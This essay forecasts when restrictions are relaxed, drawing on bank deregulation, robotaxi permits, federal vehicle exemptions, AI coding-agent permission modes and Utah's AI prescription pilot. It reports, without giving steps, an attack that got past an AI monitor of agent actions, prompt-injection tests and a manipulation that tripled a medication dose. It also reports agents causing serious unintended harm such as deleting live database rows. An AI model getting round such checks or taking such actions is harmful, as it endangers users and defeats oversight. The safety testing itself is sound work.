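Phoenix has had a driverless taxi service since 2020 and Boston has none, although officials in both cities can read the same safety record, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. Incidents don't explain the difference, since Uber's fatal crash happened in Arizona. The best evidence on why some states relax a restriction years before others comes from banking.

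### What the bank branch laws showed

In 1970 most American states limited the branches a bank could open, and some allowed none. The limits protected small local banks from bigger rivals. Over the next quarter century nearly all these states lifted the limits, one state at a time. *What Drives Deregulation?* (Kroszner and Strahan, 1999) used the differences in timing to test what makes a legislature act.

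The study covered the 39 states that still restricted bank branching in 1970. A state's wait ended when it let a company merge the banks it owned or bought into one network of branches, which was the reform with the largest economic effects. By the end of 1992, 36 states had done so. The other three waits were censored.

Their model is the Weibull model described earlier, with an added term for each state's circumstances:

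> h(t) = k·t^(k−1) × exp(β·x)

Here h(t) is the chance that a state still waiting in year t acts that year, x lists factors describing the state, and β gives the weight of each factor. h(t) rose over time, so k was above 1. Rewriting the equation in terms of the expected wait converts each weight into years. The table shows the effect of raising each factor by one standard deviation, a typical difference between states. The average wait was about 16 years.

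| Factor raised by one standard deviation | Change in the expected wait | In years |
|---|---|---|
| Small banks' share of bank assets | +30% | 4.7 later |
| Size of the insurance industry relative to banking, where banks could sell insurance | +22% | 3.5 later |
| Small banks' financial strength compared with large banks' | +15% | 2.4 later |
| Democrats' share of control over the state government | About +11% | About 2 later |
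| Small firms' share of all firms | −18% | About 3 earlier |

Small banks and insurers stood to lose business if the restrictions were relaxed, while small firms stood to get cheaper loans. States dominated by small, inefficient banks were the last to relax the restrictions, even though the public was harmed most there.

Because the effects multiply, a state one standard deviation above average in small banks and one below average in small firms would have an expected wait about 60% longer, or roughly 26 years instead of 16.

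The share of a state's banking assets held by banks that failed is the closest measure in these data to a safety record, and it had no detectable effect on when states reformed. This may be because the federal government insured deposits, so much of the cost of a failure fell outside the state. Rising failures may also have pushed all states toward reform at once, which a comparison between states cannot detect.

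When Kroszner and Strahan allowed for differences between regions, the effects of party control and of the insurance industry's size were no longer statistically significant, but the three results about small banks and small firms held up. Small banks also mattered in Congress. In 1991 the House passed an amendment on interstate branching by 210 votes to 208, and a one-standard-deviation increase in small banks' share of a state's assets made its representatives about 17% less likely to vote for it.

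For robotaxis, taxi owners and drivers are in the position of the small banks. A forecaster can infer from the banking evidence that they lengthen the wait, but nobody has estimated by how many years. The study also suggests tracking how much the protected business is worth. By the 1980s, cash machines, money market funds and computerized credit scoring had made a local banking monopoly less valuable, so small banks had less reason to defend it. Ride-hailing apps similarly made taxi owners' business less valuable, but they also created a new group of drivers with jobs to protect.

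### Studies of self-driving and drone laws

No published study of self-driving laws matches this one. The closest in method, *Managing disruptive technologies*, applies survival analysis, the family of methods that includes hazard models, to the municipal codes of 482 California cities. It measures how fast cities added drone rules, not how fast they removed them. A city's administrative capacity, its motives for acting and its neighbors' actions all helped predict when it adopted a drone policy.

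For cars, *Deciphering Autonomous Vehicle Regulations with Machine Learning* (2024) examines which of 48 states make a human backup driver optional. Voting patterns, port traffic, population density, road deaths and transit needs were among the best predictors. But the study started with 55 possible predictors for 48 states, which makes chance patterns hard to rule out. Its data also cover only one point in time, so they cannot show when a state will change its law.

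*Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024) uses interviews and a comparison of pairs of states, and finds substantial evidence that states learned from each other, helped by companies and intergovernmental organizations. A law in a neighboring state is therefore a reason to raise a forecast somewhat. But the early adopters may not be typical. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, caution that results can change if researchers study a policy before it has finished spreading.

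### Similar cars under different authorities

| Place | Legal starting point | Who must agree | Main opponents | Paid driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Governor's orders of 2015 and 2018, then a 2021 law | Nobody, if the company certifies that it meets the state's conditions | None with a formal say | Phoenix area, October 2020 |
| Texas | 2017 law allowing cars with nobody inside | Nobody at first, but the motor vehicle department since May 2026 | Some city officials, who have no power over the cars | Austin, March 2025 |
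| Florida | 2019 law allowing cars with nobody inside | No special permit | None with a formal say | Miami, January 2026 |
| California | State regulations | DMV and CPUC | Cities, transit agencies, taxi workers | San Francisco, June 2022 (Cruise) and August 2023 (Waymo) |
| New York | Law that requires a driver, with an exception for supervised tests | Legislature and governor, then city regulators in New York City | Mayor, taxi industry, unions | None, because state law doesn't allow it |
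| Boston | Governor's order of 2016 on supervised tests | Legislature and governor | Unions, including one for app drivers | None, because the state has created no permit |
| Wuhan | City permits | City authorities | Taxi drivers and companies | August 2022 |
| Beijing | City permits for a suburban test zone | City authorities | None with a formal say | July 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Transport secretary and the local taxi licensing authority | Taxi trade | None by the end of 2025, with pilots planned for 2026 |

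In Arizona, Texas and Florida, one decision by a governor or legislature opened the whole state to autonomous vehicles, and cities could do little afterwards. California's cities can't block a permit either, as the failed protests at the CPUC showed, so San Francisco has turned to the federal government. It took its complaints about Waymo there after traffic jams on July 4, 2026 (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

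Opponents of robotaxis in New York are in a stronger position because they only need the legislature to do nothing. In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew her proposal to allow robotaxis in the state outside New York City. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) lists the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions as the obstacles in the city itself. Waymo was operating in ten other US cities at the time.

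Lobbying spending is a poor predictor of whether restrictions will be relaxed. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that the two companies spent more than $15 million on New York officials in six months, but $12.7 million of that came from an Uber-backed group campaigning on car insurance, so most of the total had nothing to do with robotaxis. In September, a Waymo-backed group launched with a former head of the state's motor vehicle department among its supporters (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). This makes another attempt at legalization likely in the 2027 session, but success is much less likely. The chance that New York legalizes paid driverless rides anywhere in the state by the end of 2027 seems to be about one in six, and the chance for New York City is lower.

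In Massachusetts the clearest opponent is a union of more than 70,000 app drivers. Governor Maura Healey had planned to include a clause legalizing driverless taxis in an economic development bill. Healey dropped the clause in spring 2026, after her economic development secretary met labor leaders, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on *Boston Globe* reporting. The state has not published its reasons, but the sequence fits Kroszner and Strahan's account well, because the drivers are numerous, organized and aware of what they would lose, while future riders are harder to organize.

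Cities can relax restrictions at different times even when the national government is enthusiastic, as they did in China. Beijing allowed paid robotaxi rides with staff on board in November 2021, but Wuhan let the technology company Baidu charge for rides with no staff on board 11 months before Beijing did. Taxi drivers in Wuhan complained about lost income in 2024, but China has no independent unions, and the drivers had no legislature through which to block the robotaxis.

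Britain passed a full statute first. The Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, and the government planned to put the whole system into effect in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought a permit scheme for pilot services forward to spring 2026. London is a harder case because a taxi-like service there also needs the consent of Transport for London, which licenses the city's taxis.

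### What else differs between these places

Politics doesn't fully explain Arizona's early start. Unlike Boston, Phoenix has wide streets and little rain or snow. Companies also choose where to operate. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Future of AI Is in the States* that a business can start where the rules suit it and then press other states to follow. A state may have given permission early partly because companies already wanted to be there.

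How soon a driverless service opens after a state allows it depends heavily on the company. Waymo opened its public service in Austin seven and a half years after Texas allowed cars with nobody inside, and in Miami six and a half years after Florida did. No regulator was holding Waymo back in either state. It was still developing the technology and had put Phoenix and San Francisco first, so a forecast based only on the law would have predicted both openings far too early.

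A large market creates pressure both to relax restrictions and to keep them. New York City is a very attractive place to run taxis, so companies will keep trying to enter, but its existing taxi businesses and drivers also have more to defend.

However, weather and company priorities are poor explanations for what happened in New York and Massachusetts in 2026. In both states the governor had a proposal ready, but it failed before any company could have used it.

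### Federal exemptions and bills

The federal government sets standards for how cars are built, and states decide who may operate them. Zoox needed a federal exemption because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA (2026) published the application on March 11, 2026 and took comments until April 10. According to NHTSA, the exemption took effect on July 31, 142 days after the notice. But Zoox had filed in August 2025, at least six months before the notice, so a forecaster who counts from the notice will measure less than half of the actual wait.

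NHTSA's exemption lasts two years. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) describes support from cyclists, road safety organizations, disability groups and conservative women's groups, and opposition from transport unions. The unions lost, although unions had prevailed in Massachusetts a few months earlier. NHTSA didn't need a legislature's vote to grant the exemption. By law, it had to find that the car was as safe overall as one that met the standards, as the law firm Baker Donelson explains.

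Zoox then sought to offer paid rides in two states with the same car and the same exemption. Smart Cities Dive reported that it was still working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements. According to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*, the company announced that paid rides in Las Vegas would start on August 10, just 11 days after NHTSA announced the exemption. In San Francisco, it still needed driverless deployment permits from two agencies.

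Tesla certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs, which also have no steering wheel, without seeking an exemption. US law normally lets manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA was investigating by September 4, the day after the car entered service in Austin, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026). Tesla avoided the wait for an exemption but took on a greater risk that restrictions would be tightened again.

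General rules are moving more slowly than exceptions, as they did for drones. From 2016 through 2024, NHTSA exempted 347 imported self-driving vehicles for demonstrations and similar projects, while a rule to extend that program to American manufacturers remained unfinished. In June 2026 the Transportation Department proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the department was also working on new requirements for how such cars behave on the road. Federal rules may therefore tighten in one respect while they loosen in another.

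NHTSA wants a single national safety standard to replace the patchwork of state rules. Its data-gathering partnership with an industry group will last three years, so a binding standard is unlikely before mid-2029.

Congress has been slower still. The House passed a self-driving bill in September 2017, but the Senate's version failed the following year, and more than nine years later there was still no federal statute. The best chance of passing one in 2026 was the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill. A House committee passed it in May with only one member of each party opposed. Safety advocates objected that it would allow a rapid rollout of untested vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

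The bill had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The Democrats won the House in the midterm elections, but this may change less than it seems to, because Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee, helped introduce the bill and has said he won't start from scratch.

Congress has a long record of passing these transport laws late. It passed the last four between 13 and 33 months after the previous law had expired, two of them within 15 months. The current law expired on September 30, 2026, so a new one has about an even chance of passing by the end of 2027, 15 months later. If its provisions on self-driving cars have a 60% chance of surviving the negotiations, the chance of a federal self-driving law by then is about 30%. Such a law would open New York or Massachusetts to driverless cars only if it also stopped states from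 requiring a driver.

### How many bodies must agree

The table ranks procedures by the number of bodies that can stop a decision. The durations come from the cases in the histories, so each is based on a few decisions.

| Decision | Who can stop it | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Company or governor acts alone | One person or firm | Days, once they want to act |
| Agency staff approve an application | Staff of one agency | 42 to 198 days, median 54 |
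| Commission votes | Staff, then a majority of commissioners | 209 to 241 days, median 237 |
| Federal exemption | NHTSA, after public comment | 11 to 16 months if granted, but companies withdrew three of five petitions |
| Federal rule | Agency, its department and the White House reviewers | About 4 to 5 years, with the BVLOS rule still open after more than 5 |
| New federal statute | Committees, both houses of Congress and the president | Self-driving law open for more than 9 years |

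Each extra body that must approve a change adds time and another chance of refusal. If four bodies must agree and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, all four will agree 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The true figure could be higher or lower because the decisions may not be independent. A governor and legislature of the same party may well decide the same way, and a strong union can turn several bodies against the change at once.

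The order in the table is more reliable than the durations, but it has exceptions. A state legislature, for example, can pass a law in one session if nobody important objects.

Procedure also limits when a restriction can be relaxed. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every second year, so supporters of a bill that narrowly fails there may have to wait two years to try again. In New York, the governor's withdrawal in February 2026 made a new law that year unlikely. A forecaster should therefore put most of the probability on dates during the legislative session or around a commission's scheduled meeting.

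Agencies can sometimes change the procedure itself. Along with Zoox's exemption, NHTSA announced an interim final rule, which can take effect before the usual round of public comments. The rule lets companies seek exemptions for vehicles they have already built. A change like this is stronger evidence that restrictions will be relaxed quickly than a strategy document or a speech, because it removes a step.

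A permission that one official can grant alone is also easy to revoke. Arizona's governor allowed self-driving cars into the state by executive order and suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash in Tempe. Opponents would usually have to get a new bill through the same legislature to withdraw a right that a statute grants to every company.

### Do interests outweigh the evidence?

Some commentators think the safety evidence is already good enough and that interest groups are holding robotaxis back. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames lawyers who earn their living from car crashes, and Popa blames the taxi lobby. The Massachusetts case supports the general idea that interest groups cause delay, though the main group there was drivers. Kroszner and Strahan's finding that bank failures did not predict the timing of reform also supports it.

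The other view is that politics only determines who reviews the evidence. Once a law gives an agency the decision and sets the criteria, opponents without a relevant safety argument tend to lose. NHTSA approved Zoox despite union objections after finding equivalent safety. California's regulators rejected repeated protests against Waymo, but one of them later barred its cars from freeways because of a specific hazard.

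Each view is right about a different stage. When a legislature must still create a way for operators to get permission, organized interests are the better predictor, and another 100 million safe miles should barely change the forecast. Once it exists, politics matters less, and the forecaster should look at which findings the agency must make and whether the applicant can support them. The drone right-of-way dispute falls between these stages because pilots and drone companies are fighting over a safety rule that would also determine who pays for the equipment.

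Evidence still influences legislatures somewhat, mostly through the groups that use it. Waymo presents its New York campaign as a traffic safety effort, and disability and cycling groups supported Zoox. Mark Fagan, a transportation consultant who teaches at Harvard, told the *Globe* that policymakers find it hard to choose a direction until they know a technology's total effect on society. That effect includes jobs, which crash rates don't measure.

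The District of Columbia may provide a cleaner test. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a council member's revised bill of November 2026, which would allow robotaxis but cap each operator at 200 cars, set a deadline for wheelchair access and give ride-hailing drivers the right to organize. More than 80 people and organizations testified on the original version at a ten-hour hearing. If drivers' groups drop their opposition in return for bargaining rights, with no new safety data, that would be good evidence that a deal with those who stand to lose from robotaxis can speed up permission. Forecasters should then watch for a similar offer in New York and Massachusetts.

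## What users and developers let AI agents do

People can let an AI agent run a command or send an email without filing an application. Regulators, businesses and courts set some limits on agents, but most everyday permissions come from the person using the agent, that person's employer or the company that built it. In 2026 one developer took about 20 weeks to turn a major relaxation from an optional feature into the default, and gave a week's notice.

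### Who gives permission

That developer was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. People can give it permission to do this in four ways.

| Who decides | What the decision covers | Example in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| User, at the time | One action | Approving a request to run a command |
| User, in advance | A type of action, or a whole session | Choosing "don't ask again", or a mode that asks less often |
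| Employer | All staff | Setting everyone's starting mode, or disabling a mode |
| Developer | Everyone who has not chosen a setting | Choosing the mode in which new sessions start |

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most edits, commands and network use. In the most permissive mode, which Anthropic recommends only on isolated machines, it does almost everything unchecked. Users can block particular actions in any mode.

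When a new feature is on by default, an employer can consent to it by doing nothing. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, eligible Enterprise customers got personal agents called dots on November 18, 2026 unless an administrator opted out. Anthropic's *Release notes* set a similar date, December 9, for a new projects feature on eligible Team plans. In such cases a forecaster knows the date in advance and only has to estimate how many employers will opt out before it.

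### How much freedom users give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Claude. At the time, Claude Code still asked for approval before each action by default.

| Measure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20%, among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
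| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, among users with around 10 sessions | About 9%, among more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes, late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, early January 2026 |

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Automatic approval and interruptions can rise together because experienced users check fewer actions beforehand and step in when something goes wrong. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

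These figures do not prove that individual users became more trusting. The comparison by experience covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Following the same people over time would show whether they changed.

The figures for the longest turns describe only one turn in a thousand. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed.

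For agents built by other companies, the researchers could see only single actions, not whole sessions. They had Claude classify almost a million of these actions. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them, and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement may be lower.

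Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where a programmer can run the code to see if it works. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take as much expertise as doing it. Coding agents are therefore a doubtful reference class for agents in those fields, and a forecast based on them will probably overestimate how fast restrictions get relaxed.

### Do people trust models too little?

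Anthropic concluded that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One argument is that the longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Another is that even these turns lasted only about 42 minutes, while METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

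The comparison with METR is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. METR's five hours is how long a person would need, while the 42 minutes is how long the model ran. A fast model might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, which would leave no gap. METR's figure is also for a 50% success rate, which is too low for most unsupervised work.

Steady growth is better evidence, but a sudden jump in ability could also produce it, because people take time to adopt a new model and learn what it can do. A third kind of evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the overhang claim, but it would also happen if staff were giving models more freedom as the models improved.

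The most direct test of the claim would randomly assign users to give agents more or less freedom on similar tasks. If more freedom led to many more failures, that would be strong evidence against an overhang. So would users trying automatic approval and then going back to checking each action. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, but this is weak evidence against the claim because the number of users doubled by mid-February and many had just returned to work from the holidays.

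If the overhang is real, users and developers can loosen permissions even if the models don't improve. A forecaster who waits for the next model release before raising an estimate would then be too late.

### From asking to checking

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Low-risk actions, such as reading files, skip this review. The reviewing model blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems, and the agent usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

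| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| Week of March 23 | Team customers could turn on auto mode, with an administrator's approval |
| Week of May 18 | Pro subscribers could turn it on |
| Week of June 1 | Customers using Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft could turn it on |
| August 14 | New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode |
| September 25 to 29 | Auto mode became the default for the remaining plans and providers |
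| Late October | Anthropic began making it the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

The March terms come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, and the May and June dates come from Anthropic's weekly release summaries, including Anthropic (2026). Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that the August change took effect on schedule. Users and employers who had set a different default kept it.

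Anthropic announced the August change seven days before it took effect and said business and cloud customers would follow within about a month. According to its changelog, the general change for those customers came on September 28, 52 days after the announcement. That was about 1.7 times as long as planned, a smaller overrun than in the regulators' cases. Enterprise customers of the Claude apps were on a later schedule, with an email to administrators before any change.

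Anthropic has also reversed a relaxation within days. On July 1 it released a version of Claude Code that could carry on if the user did not answer a question within 60 seconds, according to *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026). Two version numbers later, it made the agent wait for an answer again by default, according to the release notes (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*).

Other changes are very small. In November, Anthropic let one kind of session send 20 messages, up from 10, to a user's other sessions before waiting for the user to type again. In June, it extended auto mode to the cloud providers and, in the same week, began requiring approval in a different mode for changes to certain sensitive files. A question about whether Anthropic will "loosen Claude Code's permissions" in a given month would almost always resolve Yes.

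### The evidence for the new default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that users had largely stopped reading the requests they approved. Users approved 97% of requests, compared with 93% in the figures from March. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Stronger evidence is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of its requests for individual actions.

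Many users had also turned the requests off, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode with almost no checks. Auto mode was stricter than that mode, so the change of default relaxed the restriction for some users but offered a tighter one to those who had chosen the looser mode. Users had therefore loosened the limits themselves before the developer did. Forecasters should watch for that pattern in other products, though one case cannot show how reliable it is.

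The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, one of the approval requests contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

| Who caught the dangerous command | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Auto mode only | 800 |
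| The tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Both judged the same commands, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Requiring both the testers and auto mode to approve each command would have raised the share caught only from 89% to just under 90%.

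But the testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with a real company's database. The planted commands were also unusually clear. In real work, an agent more often goes a step beyond what the user asked, and the reviewing model has to judge whether the request covered it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in March the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 such real cases. With so few cases, the 95% interval is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, so the current rate may be lower.

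Too many false alarms would make the check useless. In the March tests it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, which is low enough that few users would turn it off for that reason.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Another AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a live company database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

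This comparison uses real work but is harder to interpret. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's guide recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, where an error is more likely to be serious. The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session was flagged. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer and get more done, so equal rates of serious harm per session would mean less serious harm per unit of work in auto mode.

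Two outside companies ran further tests for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic used some of them to improve it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or file that it reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models without the extra check, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

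Anthropic sells Claude Code, chose what to measure and paid for the outside tests. It also gains from the change, since by its own figures, business customers' developers who use auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. These interests are no reason to dismiss the results, and the experiment's main result is too large to be explained by how it was presented. Waymo's safety figures became more convincing when IIHS did its own comparison, and an independent group with access to session data could do the same for auto mode.

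### Simon Willison's objections

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog about AI tools, agrees that asking people to approve one action after another does not keep them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that a check that catches 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through. Prompt injection worries him more than accidents do, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on it.

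Willison's deeper objection, which he raised when auto mode came out in March, is that he does not trust protections based on AI because they may not give the same answer every time. He would rather run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where fixed rules limit which files and networks they can reach. Anthropic replies that sandboxes are safe but take a lot of work to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need outside access.

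In late August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had found an attack that got past auto mode in most attempts. A month later, Anthropic extended the default to its remaining Claude Code customers.

Anthropic compared auto mode with what users were doing, while Willison compares it with a safer design. Anthropic's comparison was the better guide to whether the default would change, because the company only had to decide that the new setting was no worse than the old one. Willison's objections are more useful for estimating the chance that restrictions will be tightened again. A published attack did not lead Anthropic to tighten them, but an attack that harmed many customers might, and the company could then restore manual approval with a single update.

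### Buying things and sending messages

OpenAI has quickly given its consumer agents new powers but still requires more human approval for payments. It launched its personal agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*). A user connects apps, chooses what the dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. According to Fortune, by December dots could send email and make purchases through connected accounts.

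On November 13, 45 days after the launch, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card number. The feature began with US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the agent helps prepare the purchase, but the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI relaxed a limit on what the agent may do while still requiring human supervision.

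OpenAI told Steele that it expects users to delegate more over time, but it gave no date. Restrictions on payments may loosen more slowly than those on coding did, because a payment sends money to somebody else and is often harder to undo than a bad code edit. OpenAI also needs the cooperation of card networks and sellers, and some retailers already ban AI agents from their sites.

An agent can send a message without a card network, so the user and the developer can allow it by themselves, but nobody can reliably take back an email after the recipient has read it. Reading private information is a separate permission. In November, Anthropic began letting US subscribers link their bank accounts to Claude to see their balances and ask questions about their money, but linking an account does not give Claude permission to spend that money.

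Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that the company's competing agent, Muse, had attracted more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about a month and a half, according to CNA. That figure counts people who set up an account and does not show how many let Muse buy things or send messages without asking, so it cannot be used to compare Muse's permissions with those of dots.

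The Wallet's launch would not count as a Yes on the earlier question about purchases of $500 or more, because a person must still approve every payment made through it. That requirement covers only Wallet payments, so anyone resolving the question would also have to check what dots can buy through other connected accounts.

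## What regulators, businesses and courts let AI agents do

A developer can let its agent run commands by updating its software, but somebody else has to agree before the agent can prescribe medicine or use an online shop. The best-documented case is in medicine, because Utah published an agreement that sets out how doctors' supervision of an AI system is supposed to decrease at each stage.

### Prescriptions in Utah

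Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets the state waive some of its rules for one company for a limited time. The state's Office of AI Policy needs consent from the agency that regulates the field before it can waive a rule. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed on October 24, 2025, gave the startup Doctronic 12 months to use AI to renew prescriptions.

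The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label. The system checks a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

In its first year the state also approved a pilot that goes further. Nolla Health's app can issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

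| What doctors do | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, first prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review prescriptions afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Weekly |

Doctronic has moved through these stages more slowly than one would expect from the small numbers involved. The service started in December 2025 (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). On July 6, 255 days after the agreement, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to move to the next stage soon (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

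The state has since made the first stage harder to move past. Under the original terms, 250 cases in total were enough. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 renewals, and the office must approve the move. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement, the total has risen to 2,250.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data from the Utah radio station KUER showing that patients made 2,317 requests from January through September and the AI completed fewer than 600. At that pace, 2,250 completed renewals would take at least 34 months, and the pilot can last at most 36 months, even with both extensions the law allows. Common groups such as blood pressure drugs would reach 250 renewals much sooner. Doctors' advance review will therefore probably end one group at a time, so a forecasting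 question should name the group.

The first term ended in October 2026, and the office had said that continuing would require a new decision. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open in November, so the state has apparently extended it.

### How good is the evidence?

Doctronic's results for the first five months cover cases that its own doctors reviewed. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of them, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company prefers to quote 97% agreement, but that figure appears to use a more generous test, counting a renewal as correct if either of two doctors approved it. Doctors found the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them instead of recommending renewal.

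In the later data, both reviewing doctors disagreed with 13 renewals on safety grounds. If the doctors reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed, those 13 are more than 2% of the renewals they reviewed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for the state.

The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the system is safe without a doctor. The objection is strong because the reviewing doctors judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor checking its notes might miss it too. Researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, add that nothing published shows that the system can see laboratory results, although some drugs on the list need regular blood tests.

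Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot from the news. In March, eleven of its members asked the state to stop it, and the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) points out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The department also said the law had not required it to consult the board, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

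Like the cities that protested against Waymo, the board had no veto, but it gained some influence. The state now discusses new proposals with a working group from the board and has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including a treatment for irregular heartbeats. The board's letter may not have caused every change.

A security test had even less effect. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that researchers tricked the system behind the service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* explains that the state concluded the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and let it continue.

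The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself, and a licensed doctor's name goes on every renewal, so an injured patient has somebody to sue.

### Other states and Washington

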